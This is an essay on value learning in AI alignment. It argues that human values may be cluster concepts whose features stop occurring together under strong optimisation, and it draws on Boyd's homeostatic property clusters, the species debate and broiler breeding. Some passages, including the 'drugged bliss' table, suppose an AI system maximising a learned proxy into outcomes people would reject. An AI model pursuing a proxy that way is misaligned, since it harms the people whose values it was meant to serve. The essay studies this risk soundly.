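# Learning human values as clustered concepts rather than single objectives

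## The proposal and the terms it needs

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings and writing, instead of having its designers specify those values by hand. Most work on value learning assumes that the system should infer a single objective, a function that scores every outcome, and then maximise that score. A less common proposal treats values such as fairness or a good life as cluster concepts, which are loose bundles of features that usually occur together. Under this proposal, a system might learn such a concept quite well and still do harm by maximising it.

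### Value learning and its usual target

The case for having machines learn values starts with how hard values are to write down. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that philosophers cannot agree on how to paraphrase happiness into other abstract words, let alone into something a computer can evaluate. When a task is too complex to program, engineers have a machine learn it, and Petersen would do the same with values. The proposal concerns final values, which an agent seeks for their own sake. A chess program that learns to protect its queen has learned only an instrumental value, since it will give up the queen whenever that wins the game.

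Daniel Dewey proposed a formal version in 2011. As the LessWrong wiki entry *Value Learning* describes it, Dewey's agent starts with a pool of possible utility functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome, and a probability that each is the right one. The agent updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. It scores an outcome $w$ by the weighted average

$$\hat{U}(w) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid \text{evidence}) \, U_i(w)$$

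and picks the actions with the highest expected score. The agent is unsure what the objective is, but it still has one and still maximises it. Petersen notes that the full calculation is hopelessly intractable, and that the agent also needs a further standard, a "value criterion", to tell it what would make one candidate function more correct than another.

Current language models are trained with a simpler method related to this scheme, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and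 that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values. The 87% figure partly reflects the sample, which they drew from papers citing four well-known works on training from feedback, where maximising a reward is part of the method. They also found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. This result is harder to explain by sampling, though annotators agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper had given a definition.

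### What a cluster concept is

A cluster concept applies when enough of a set of features are present, with no particular feature required. The idea of a good life is an example. Health, friendship, freedom and pleasure all count towards one, but a person with a chronic illness can still live well, and so can a monk who has given up much of his freedom and pleasure. Someone with all four is almost certainly living well, and someone with none of them is not.

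The concept is useful because its features tend to occur together. Healthy people can keep up friendships more easily, friends bring pleasure, and freedom lets people leave what makes them miserable. A listener who hears that someone has two or three of the features can guess at the rest. The concept's normal conditions are the circumstances in which this guessing works. A drug that gave its user constant pleasure while they lost every friend would fall outside those conditions, and it would be unclear whether the phrase "a good life" applied. Biologists and philosophers have described species in similar terms, and Richard Boyd's version, the homeostatic property cluster, adds that causal mechanisms hold the features together.

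### The argument in four steps

The proposal runs as follows, and a different kind of evidence bears on each step.

1. Human values are cluster concepts. Philosophical argument about kinds and definitions bears on this, as does psychological research on how people apply words like "happy" and "good".
2. The features of these concepts go together only under normal conditions. This is a factual claim about correlations, which surveys and other measurements can check.
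3. Strong optimisation leaves those conditions. Mathematics can show when this must happen, and experiments on trained models can show whether it does.
4. A system that has learned such a concept should therefore not push it to the maximum. This is a claim about what to do, and it depends on what the alternatives would cost.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for outcomes that score high on a measure. Choosing the best of a billion plans applies far more of it than choosing the best of three. A proxy is a measurable or learned stand-in for what someone wants. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. For example, a school that pays teachers by exam results may raise results without educating its pupils better. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that passes a threshold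 instead of seeking the best one. A satisficing flat-hunter takes the first place that is dry, affordable and close to work.

Goodhart's law, put this way, assumes that there is a target from which the proxy can diverge. Charlie Steiner's essay *Goodhart* denies that people have a fixed set of preferences that could be this target. Inferring what a person wants requires choosing a model of the person, so one can only compare inferred values with other inferred values. The cluster view leads to a similar conclusion. Outside normal conditions, the concept may no longer pick out a target for the proxy to diverge from.

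### Who holds which step

Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, comes closest to making the whole argument in one place. It begins with physical strength. People with a strong grip mostly have strong arms too, so we can use one word for both, but the person with the strongest grip is rarely the person with the strongest arms. Alexander thinks happiness works the same way. Scandinavian countries rank as the happiest when pollsters ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. A child learns the word "happiness" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, which don't show which of these ingredients the word refers to. Two people might therefore learn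 slightly different concepts, agree on 99.9% of questions, and never notice the difference until somebody asked them whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

Alexander thinks moral systems diverge more seriously at the extremes than measures of happiness do. The strongest arm-wrestler still has a decent grip, but some utilitarians might have to endorse converting the universe into blissful nervous tissue, which a religious moralist would consider an abomination. Alexander compares moral systems to train lines that share track through San Francisco and then split toward opposite ends of the map.

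The essay thus covers the first two steps and much of the third, though it considers extreme power over the world rather than optimisation. It does not cover the fourth. Alexander calls the problem potentially impossible, and adds that it troubles only those who think ethics is about our own conception of morality. Anyone who believes in a moral fact independent of that conception can aim at the fact instead. A reader commenting as sconn drew the practical conclusion, which is to stick to things that at least a few moral systems agree are good. Another commenter, Simon_Jester, replied that this is sound advice for everyone now alive, because nobody alive can remake the world, but that it gets difficult for a being who could. That difficulty matters because the advice is most needed for very capable AI systems.

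In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey raises a more basic objection to Alexander's account of happiness. He argues that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated across their whole range, because the most meaningful lives are spent struggling against adversity for an important goal. If he is right, the normal conditions that the argument depends on, in which features of happiness go together, don't exist for these two features. This is an empirical question, and the answer could easily differ between values.

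The mathematician Stuart Armstrong treats the breakdown of concepts as an engineering problem. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down, as the ether did in physics. A discovery can cause this without any optimisation. The claim about strong optimisation also requires that a hard search goes wherever the scores are high, and that familiar circumstances are a small part of what is possible. Armstrong's response is to work on concept extrapolation, meaning ways of extending a learned concept to situations where its original features have separated. One can therefore accept that concepts break down and try to repair them instead of limiting optimisation.

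Some people also doubt maximising for reasons that do not rely on clusters. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a critique of AI alignment drawing on anthropology, questions the assumption that the right values make good optimisation targets. It accepts optimisation in logistics and route planning but objects to it in relationships, care and identity. Roland Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, takes the body as a model. Biological needs have an optimal zone, and exceeding it is bad for that need as well as for the others. This argument would hold even for a value with a single sharp definition. It also requires more than satisficing, because the system must actively avoid excess.

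### Values as concepts with a feeling attached

The first step requires a psychological account of what a value is, and *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Kaj Sotala, 2016) offers one. The paper criticizes the standard notion of a preference, which treats whatever happens between a person's situation and their choice as a black box. For example, in a test called "Less Is More", children receive the treats on whichever tray they do not point at, and three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule. A model that bases preferences on choices would infer that they want fewer treats.

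Sotala's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, where a value function estimates how much future reward an agent can expect from a given state. To use such a function, a brain has to group situations that lead to similar rewards, and Sotala suggests that concepts do this grouping. In this account, human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has previously received rewards, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain stores the estimate, at least in part, as affect, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to the concept. This feeling changes with context. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but salt-deprived rats both want and like them, and a familiar route home can become unpleasant to someone walking it alone at night.

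An example from American property law shows what the black box leaves out. The law traditionally held that a landowner controlled the space above the land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision, on the ground that every transcontinental flight would otherwise expose its operator to countless trespass suits. On Sotala's reading, the narrower concept of ownership took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. In the terms used here, control of the ground and control of the sky had gone together until a new technology separated them. A system that had learned only the rule "ownership extends upwards without limit" could not have told which part people cared about.

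Sotala's definition gives a reason to expect values to fit the situations that formed them, but Sotala never says that values are cluster concepts, and the value learner sketched in the paper would still use its map of concepts and feelings to rank outcomes. Sotala also concedes that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) describes values similarly, in terms of learned linguistic concepts connected by association and feeling, and says that this account is almost certainly wrong in many details. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* also defines values as concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves, but describes minds as replacing a mixed set of them with simpler ones that generalise better. If AI systems do this, a value that starts training as a cluster might end up much simpler.

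### The case against a single maximiser

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make the most thorough case against modelling people as maximisers of one function. They reject four linked assumptions: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should maximise that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should maximise an aggregate of their preferences.

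Their objections to the first of these matter most here. Systems that learn from human behaviour commonly assume that the probability of a choice $c$ follows

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

where $\beta$ runs from zero, for random choice, towards infinity, for perfect choice. Mistakes on this model are noise. Real mistakes are systematic: people fear losses more than they welcome equal gains, misjudge small probabilities, and satisfice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and thought, which would let a system infer a goal even from a failed plan.

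They also object to reward functions, which add up a score for each moment. Whether an act keeps a promise depends on what somebody said earlier, so a moment-by-moment score doesn't reflect this unless the description of the present moment includes the promise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are not basic either. People construct them from reasons, which involve "thick" concepts such as *helpful*, *healthy* or *beautiful* that both describe and evaluate. They therefore split a decision into three stages. A person evaluates the options under several distinct concepts, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. The weighing may leave some options unranked. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a compatible view from biology, in which different contexts trigger different and often inconsistent values in evolved creatures.

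A person could balance several sharply defined values, so none of this shows that each thick concept is itself a cluster. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow normative standards that suit their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and they want the people affected to negotiate those standards. They do not recommend satisficing for AI systems.

### The reply that one function can hold a cluster

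A defender of the single objective can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a function can be as complicated as one likes. For example, a utility function can represent the cluster by giving a life one point if at least three of health, friendship, freedom and pleasure are above some level, and zero otherwise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions, unlike moment-by-moment rewards, can cover whole histories, including promises.

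Some criticisms of single objectives apply only to a particular kind of single objective. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to collapsing several goals into a weighted sum, $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, because no choice of weights will select some reasonable compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 on friendship and 0 on pleasure, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to one, the third policy always gets a weighted score of 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5. A function that takes the lower of the two scores is also a single objective, and it selects the third policy.

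Incommensurable values are an exception. *The Specification Trap* (2025) cites Isaiah Berlin's view that no common measure ranks liberty, equality and mercy, and points out that a utility function puts every outcome on one scale whether or not such a measure exists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom. They cite experiments that found gaps of this kind in people's preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. But the features of a cluster concept need not be incommensurable, so the exception does not defeat the reply for clusters in general.

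People still disagree about whether a system could learn the right function, and about whether anyone should trust it to act on the function it has learned. An invented example shows the difficulty.

| Life | Friendship | Pleasure | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, going well | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Ordinary, going badly | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Drugged bliss, no friends | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

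Both functions put the two ordinary lives in the same order, so a learner cannot tell from lives like these which function is right. But the functions differ completely on the third life, and a system that maximises the sum will pursue it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more radical version of the problem. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a liking for apples explains the purchases, but so does a degenerate function that gives a score of one to exactly that sequence. An observer cannot rule out the second explanation from the choices alone without assumptions about what human values are like.

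Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, suggest that some of those assumptions should come from the concepts people use to understand a situation. What people value depends on these concepts, and the paper's formal analysis shows that a learner that ignores them can be systematically wrong about the values. The paper proposes inferring concepts and values together.

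*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that values have a rational structure, in which people value some things because they serve others, so a learner can infer attitudes it has never observed. For example, a system can infer that people would hate a novel catastrophe, even if nobody has expressed a view on it, because it would destroy so much that they are known to care about. This works well when every feature of a good life supports the same judgment, as with a catastrophe. In the third row of the table, friendship and pleasure support opposite judgments, and reasoning from means to ends cannot determine which should take priority.

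## What the species debate says about kinds without definitions

A learner that has only seen friendship and pleasure together cannot tell what to do when one occurs without the other. Knowing why they occurred together, and when that cause stops working, would help. Philosophers of biology have asked the same questions about the features of species for decades. Members of a species share many features, none of them strictly required, yet biologists make good predictions from species membership.

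### Why species resist definition

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and so supports reliable inference from some members to others. Chemical elements are the standard example. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons, and the number of protons explains much of how gold behaves. Essentialism is the view that every natural kind has an essence, a property that all and only its members have and that explains their other features.

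Species do not fit this pattern. *Species, Variability, and Integration* points out that organisms vary enormously within a species, while members of different species can be alike in both body and genes. A tiger born with three legs and no stripes is still a tiger. *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* distinguishes features that help biologists identify a species from features that could define it. It argues that no internal feature, genetic or bodily, can define a species, because other members may lack the feature or their descendants may evolve a different one.

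Evolution also makes it hard to draw boundaries between species over time. Each generation belongs to the same species as its parents by any sensible test, yet after a million years the descendants may belong to a different species. No generation was the first of the new species, so any date for the change is partly a matter of choice. Hybrids also blur the boundaries between living populations. Wolves and coyotes look and live differently, but they can produce fertile offspring, and many wild canids in eastern North America descend from both.

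Ring species also pose a logical problem for defining species by interbreeding. The greenish warbler lives in a ring of populations around the Tibetan Plateau. Neighbouring populations interbreed most of the way round, but the two forms that meet in Siberia mostly do not. If A belongs to the same species as B, and B to the same species as C, then A should belong to the same species as C. Interbreeding does not follow this rule, so it cannot by itself define "same species". Geneticists have since found old breaks in the warbler's ring and a little mixing where the ends meet, so it is a less perfect example than textbooks suggest, but the problem remains for any chain in which neighbours interbreed and the ends do not.

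### Three species concepts and two bears

Biologists have responded with more than twenty definitions of what a species is in general. The best known, Ernst Mayr's, counts populations as one species if they interbreed in nature and are reproductively isolated from other such groups. Ecological definitions, such as Leigh Van Valen's, count a lineage as a species if it occupies its own niche. Ancestry-based definitions treat a species as a branch of the evolutionary tree, and many require the branch to include an ancestor and all of its descendants.

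Brown bears and polar bears show how these definitions can disagree. The two produce fertile hybrids, and in the Canadian Arctic some wild hybrids have bred with brown bears. Read strictly, Mayr's definition makes them one species, but biologists who use it usually tolerate occasional hybrids and count two. The ecological definition also gives two, since polar bears hunt seals from sea ice and brown bears mostly live on land and eat almost anything.

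How ancestry groups species depends on which DNA one examines. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mothers to offspring, places the brown bears of some Alaskan islands closer to polar bears than to other brown bears. On that evidence, any branch that includes all brown bears also includes polar bears. The rest of the genome mostly places brown bears and polar bears on separate branches.

*Natural Kindness* (Slater, 2014) discusses two kinds of fruit fly with the opposite pattern. *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look so similar that biologists at first thought them physically identical, but they do not interbreed. Mayr's definition therefore counts them as separate species, though someone sorting by appearance would have grouped them together.

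Gene flow, way of life and descent are all real features of populations, and they usually identify the same groups, so biologists can use "species" for most purposes without saying which definition they mean. The concept of a species is therefore rather like a cluster concept, and bears are a case where its features only partly coincide.

Michael Ghiselin and David Hull argued instead that a species is an individual rather than a kind. It is a single historical thing, like a family or a nation. Each tiger is a part of its species, and tigers no more need a common essence than a person's liver and left hand do. The species began at one time and place and will end at another. On this view, an animal exactly like a tiger that evolved on another planet would not be a tiger.

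Slater reports that this view has broad support among philosophers and biologists, though he is sceptical of it. He also points out that it helps little with other biological categories, such as cells, proteins and ecosystems. It does not suit concepts like friendship either, because two relationships can both be friendships without any historical connection between them.

### Boyd's homeostatic property clusters

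Richard Boyd proposed an account that keeps species as natural kinds without giving them essences. He first published it in 1988, while defending the view that there are moral facts, and applied it to species at length in *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999). Boyd defines a kind by a set of properties that often occur together and the causal mechanisms that make them do so. He calls these mechanisms homeostatic, by analogy with the processes that keep body temperature steady.

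Boyd lists several such mechanisms for species. Members of a population exchange genes only with each other, and they face similar selection pressures. Some of their genes work well only in combination, and the way embryos develop limits which variants can arise. Organisms also change their surroundings in ways that affect which traits are useful, so one property in a cluster can help maintain another. A beaver's teeth, for example, let it build dams, and life in the resulting pond favours webbed feet.

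Boyd treats the imperfect clustering as a fact about the world that more research would not remove. A member of a kind may lack some of the properties, and some of the mechanisms may fail to act on it. Scientists have to investigate causes to find out how much each property matters, because they cannot learn this from the meaning of the word. Boyd expects borderline cases that no further facts would settle, and he thinks a sharper term would often be worse for science. A biologist could draw an exact line through a zone of hybrids, but the line would not match any difference in what causes the animals' traits. The properties and mechanisms can also change over time while the kind persists, so gradual evolution is no objection to the account.

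An invented example shows how such a loose grouping can still support prediction. Suppose that half the animals on an island belong to one species. Each member has each of five features with a probability of 0.9, and each of the other animals has each feature with a probability of 0.1. About 41% of the members then lack at least one of the five features, so no feature defines the species. But someone who has seen three of the features can predict a fourth with this probability:

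$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^4 + 0.5 \times 0.1^4}{0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3} \approx 0.90$$

Suppose the mechanisms stop working and the features spread independently through all the animals. Each feature still occurs in half of the animals, but an animal with three of the features now has only a 50% chance of having a fourth. An observer who counted each feature separately would notice no change.

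According to Boyd, people predict successfully because they have fitted their categories to causes in the world, a fit he calls accommodation. This explains why some past patterns are projectable, meaning that people can rely on them in cases not yet observed, while others are not. In an example Slater borrows from Christopher Peacocke, fifty reds in a row on a roulette wheel known to be fair give no reason to expect a fifty-first, because nothing is causing the run.

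The account has difficulty with species whose members come in several forms. A caterpillar shares few visible features with the butterfly it becomes, and one can infer little about a peahen's plumage from a peacock's train. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* describes this problem as not yet satisfactorily resolved. It proposes redefining co-occurrence in terms of information theory, so that the connection between properties no longer depends simply on how many of them the members share.

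### Whether a cluster needs a mechanism

Slater accepts clusters but argues that homeostatic mechanisms are neither sufficient nor necessary for them. He argues against sufficiency with the example of a thermostat in a guest room. The thermostat is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, but it keeps the room warm only while it has power. A robot could monitor the thermostat and switch it back on, but then we would have to explain why the robot keeps working. So knowing that a mechanism exists isn't enough to conclude that the features will stay together, without also knowing the conditions under which it runs.

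He adds a problem raised by the philosopher Carl Craver. On Boyd's account, liver cells in two people belong to the same kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties. But then we need to know what makes the two mechanisms the same kind. If the answer is another mechanism, the same question applies to that one.

The fruit flies are part of Slater's case against necessity. The two species do not exchange genes, so gene exchange cannot explain why they are so alike. They inherited their shared features from a common ancestor, and little has disturbed those features since. Slater thinks "homeostasis" is the wrong word for features that persist because nothing has interfered with them. A species can even remain a good category for a doctor or an ecologist working on a shorter timescale while selection is pulling it apart, for instance by favouring very large and very small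 individuals over those in between.

Slater therefore defines natural kinds by their stability, whatever produces it. The stability he has in mind is "cliquish". If three members of a close group of friends are at the mall, the others are probably there too, even if none of them will stay for long. Write $[\phi]$ for a whole cluster of properties, and $[\phi_1]$, $[\phi_2]$ and so on for parts of it. Slater's condition for an object $x$ is roughly

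$$p \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \big( ([\phi_1]x \Rightarrow [\phi]x) \wedge ([\phi_2]x \Rightarrow [\phi]x) \wedge \dots \big)$$

The double arrow means "makes it probable that", and the arrow with a box means "if this were so, then". So having part of the cluster must make the rest probable, and this must remain true under every relevant supposition $p$.

What counts as relevant depends on the inquiry. Slater takes an example from Marc Lange, who reports that anthropologists believe people of entirely Native American heritage have blood type O or A. This may be so only because the small group that first crossed from Siberia included nobody with the gene for type B. A slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have changed the pattern. That possibility doesn't matter to a doctor choosing blood for a transfusion, so the pattern is stable enough for medicine. Physical conditions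 also matter, since the features of some cell types may cluster reliably in a living body but not in a laboratory dish.

*Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) argues that Slater gives up too much. In 2013, biologists found tiny gears on the hind legs of a young planthopper that synchronise the insect's legs when it jumps. It was reasonable to expect the same gears in other young planthoppers, because a structure that complex must have some genetic, developmental or evolutionary cause, and the others probably share it. A list of features already known to cluster gives no reason to expect this, because gears weren't on it. One could reply that complex organs are usually shared within a species and that this is itself a stable pattern, but the pattern would still leave open whether this particular structure belonged to the cluster.

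Onishi and Serpico's other objection is that a kind's features can change with conditions. Gold melts when heated, and liquid gold has different properties from solid gold. Slater could describe a separate cluster for each temperature, but they argue that without some knowledge of the underlying process, he could not explain why both clusters belong to gold or infer one from the other.

Slater grants that finding a mechanism can help scientists judge whether a cluster is stable, so the remaining disagreement is partly about whether mechanisms belong in the definition of a kind. Someone deciding whether to trust a cluster in new conditions needs evidence more than a definition. Knowledge of the mechanism is often the best evidence available, because past correlations alone cannot show what will happen in conditions nobody has observed. This is a reason to want a value learner to understand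 why the features of a good life go together, and not only that they do.

### What selection for growth did to chickens

Poultry breeders have, in effect, tested what happens to a cluster under strong selection for one of its features. Since the 1950s they have bred broilers, the chickens raised for meat, to grow very fast. In *Growth, Efficiency, and Yield of Commercial Broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised three strains with the same feed and care. Two came from research flocks kept without further selection since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days old, the birds averaged 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams respectively. Since the strains were raised the same way, most of the difference must be genetic.

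Their legs did not keep up. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles et al., 2008) assessed how well about 51,000 British broilers could walk. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk at all, even though farms had already culled many of the lamest birds. The study had no unselected flock for comparison, and birds with more space and longer periods of darkness walked better, but breed was also a risk factor. Farmers also have to restrict the feed of the birds they keep for breeding, because those that eat freely become obese and reproduce badly.

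In an ordinary flock, a chick that gains weight well is probably healthy. Among the wild ancestors of chickens, a bird that outgrew its legs would have been easy prey, so natural selection kept weight and leg strength roughly in proportion. A broiler lives indoors with no predators and food a few steps away, and breeders chose its ancestors largely for growth. The mechanism that had connected weight with sound legs no longer operated, so weight stopped being a reliable sign of health.

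Most of the cluster survived in broilers, which still have feathers, a beak and a gizzard and are easily recognized as chickens, because the mechanisms of inheritance and development that produce those features still work. So one can project a cluster only as far as its mechanisms operate, and this can differ from feature to feature. Some features have no mechanism actively maintaining them, and Slater's fruit flies suggest that one can project these only until something disturbs them. In a good life, pleasure is usually connected with friendship, but a drug that supplies pleasure directly removes that connection.

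Breeders also repaired some of the damage. *Twenty-Five Years of Selection for Improved Leg Health in Purebred Broiler Lines* (Kapell et al., 2012) analysed the records of lines that a breeding company had selected for leg health as well as weight. Leg defects became less common over the period. High weight was genetically associated with bad legs, but only fairly weakly, so there was room to improve both. This worked because the company knew that legs mattered and could inspect them, but such selection does not protect a trait that nobody records.

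### Kinds and the purposes of the people who use them

Boyd wanted mechanisms to settle which kinds exist. Craver doubts that they can, because people have to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, and how much detail to include when comparing two of them. Mechanisms and clusters may also not match neatly. Onishi and Serpico give the example of HIV, which people can catch in several ways that all lead to the same illness. The difference between sex and shared syringes matters to an official trying to prevent infections, but a doctor treating patients can ignore it. Onishi and Serpico conclude that any satisfactory account of natural kinds will include human interests, but that this does not make kinds arbitrary, since whether a classification serves a given purpose depends on how the world is.

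Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, proposes that natural kinds are the categories that would serve both us and a wide range of "neighboring agents", meaning inquirers whose scientific aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. This requirement is meant to limit how much human purposes matter. If natural kinds were just the categories that serve our own aims, then people who cared only about picking out three particular ceiling fans and one geranium would make those four objects a natural kind, which Franklin-Hall finds absurd.

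Clusters help explain why such inquirers would agree. One biologist might study birds' songs and another their bones. If songs and bones belong to the same cluster, both will find it useful to sort the birds into the same species. But Franklin-Hall notes that some features of the immune system vary a great deal within a species, and that patterns of tooth wear can depend more on where an animal lives than on its species. Scientists who studied only such features might want different categories. The natural abstraction hypothesis, a related idea in AI research, is that different learners will tend to arrive at the same concepts.

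In *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'* (2022), Ingo Brigandt argues that the search for a single theory of natural kinds has probably been futile. He argues that philosophers should instead study each kind together with the aims people have in using it, including ethical and political aims as well as scientific ones. For example, a conservation agency deciding which bears to protect may have good reasons to classify the animals differently than a geneticist would.

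If Brigandt is right, a system that learned a human category only from its observable features would miss part of what determines how to apply it to new cases. This seems especially likely for values, since people use words like "fair" to settle disputes and assign blame as well as to make predictions. Franklin-Hall's account gives more reason to hope that an AI system would form the same categories as people, but only where the relevant features cluster and the system's aims are close enough to ours.

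### Kinds as paths of development

Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, object that cluster accounts usually compare things at a single moment, when sometimes two things belong to the same kind because of the path they are on. "Homeorhetic" comes from the Greek for "similar flow". They borrow the biologist Conrad Waddington's picture of a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. At a fork, a small push can determine which valley the ball enters. After that, the sides of the valley guide it, and small pushes make little difference.

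On this account, a new kind begins at a fork, and members of a kind belong together because the same forces keep them on the same path. Two members may look quite different if one is near the start of the path and the other near the end, and things that look alike may belong to different kinds. Serpico and Guala illustrate this with Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin's theory of agrarian states. As a state's population approaches what its land can support, the surplus available to its elites shrinks. Some states then collapse, some enter long periods of internal conflict, and some expand into empires. Shortly before the fork, states heading for very different outcomes might have similar populations and incomes.

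Cancer shows why this matters when the properties in a cluster no longer occur together. Inflammation or some other disturbance may push a population of cells onto a cancerous path. Later mutations and changes in gene regulation can then keep the cells there after the original disturbance has gone. For Serpico and Guala, recovery often means finding a new path to a healthier state, since the old one may no longer be open. Broilers are similar, in that moving them to a farmyard would not give them the legs that broilers had in 1957.

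The account supplements Boyd's more than it replaces it. Serpico and Guala accept that many scientific categories have no sharp boundaries, and they leave it to scientists to find out how reversible a given path is. They also admit that researchers often cannot locate a fork exactly and may infer only afterwards that there was one. This limits the account's use as a warning to someone relying on a cluster that is about to split.

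### Testing a cluster by disturbing it

If a cluster is only as reliable as its mechanisms, we can assess it by disturbing those mechanisms. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes doing this for general intelligence in AI systems. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory, and Reynolds suggests that general intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, made up of such abilities and the mechanisms that keep them together. In a person, the mechanisms include memory consolidation and the strategies people use to compensate when one ability is under strain.

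Reynolds responds to an evaluation by Hendrycks and colleagues that tests each AI system once, in ten areas, and gives each area a tenth of the total score. Reynolds objects that equal weights are misleading, because a system that cannot retain anything new is missing something more important than one that is merely slow. A single test also cannot distinguish a lasting ability from one that depends on temporary support. For example, a system might appear to remember a user's preferences only because the earlier conversation is still in its input.

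The proposed tests change the conditions in three ways. Evaluators wait a day, three days or a week and then retest in a fresh session. They take away supports such as search tools and long inputs, wholly or in part. They also rephrase questions or require the system to apply a skill in an unfamiliar area. After each change, they calculate the correlation between the system's old and new scores across the ten areas. With $\bar{r}$ as the average correlation, obtained through a standard statistical transformation, the profile stability index is

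$$\text{pCSI} = \frac{1 + \bar{r}}{2}$$

A score of 1 means the pattern of strengths and weaknesses has stayed the same. Two other indices measure whether the system retains what evaluators teach it and whether it corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts. Reynolds multiplies the three indices and takes the cube root, so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on another. For example, indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, whereas a simple average would give 0.67.

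Reynolds also uses these tests to separate supports that extend an ability from supports that stand in for a missing one. In an invented comparison, two systems each score 80% on retrieving information. When evaluators remove the supports, one falls to 65% and the other to 20%. Only the system that falls to 65% has much ability of its own.

The scores in the paper are illustrations, so whether real AI systems have a cluster of this kind remains open. Reynolds describes a profile index near 0.5 as halfway to random reorganisation, but by the formula 0.5 means no correlation, which is already random. A system that lost half its ability in every area would still score 1, so Reynolds recommends reporting average performance alongside the index.

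A more basic problem with the profile index as a test of a cluster is that it measures only whether one system keeps its pattern of abilities. Slater considered this sort of stability and rejected it as an account of natural kinds, because prediction relies on some features making the others likely. To test that, evaluators would need to disturb many systems in the same way and check whether those that still reasoned well also still remembered and learned well. One could test a value concept similarly by finding people or societies in unusual conditions and checking whether the features of a good life still predict one another there.

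## The argument that goodness is a cluster of this sort

In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd argues that moral goodness is itself a homeostatic property cluster, and that societies have in effect tested it by living under different arrangements and learning what people need and what allows them to meet those needs together. For example, Boyd thinks people could not fully see what was morally peculiar about slavery until they had learned from the first limited democracies how democracy supports other human goods.

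Boyd argues for moral realism, the view that moral statements are true or false, that their truth is largely independent of anyone's moral opinions, and that ordinary moral reasoning can bring people closer to the truth. He aims only to show that this view is defensible, by working through one theory of goodness that would make it true. He calls the theory homeostatic consequentialism because it judges actions, policies and characters by their effects on a cluster of goods.

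### The goods and what keeps them together

The theory starts from human needs, and human goods are the things that satisfy them. Some needs are physical or medical. Others are psychological or social, and Boyd's tentative list of these includes love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, intellectual and artistic appreciation and expression, and physical recreation. He leaves the list open because he thinks finding out what people need takes difficult empirical research.

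Boyd then claims that these goods cluster under a wide variety of circumstances, partly because they support each other directly when people have them "in balance or moderation". For instance, people who work on a project together often become friends, and friends look after each other in illness. Boyd suggests that psychological and social mechanisms also keep the goods together, including mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, customs and rules of courtesy, and ready access to education and information. He means the clustering to hold across a society and not just within one life, so that meeting one person's needs tends to help others meet theirs.

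Boyd defines moral goodness by this cluster and the mechanisms that unify it. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it fosters the goods or strengthens the mechanisms. A law that widened access to schooling could be good in both ways, because learning meets a need and educated citizens may be better at keeping a democracy going.

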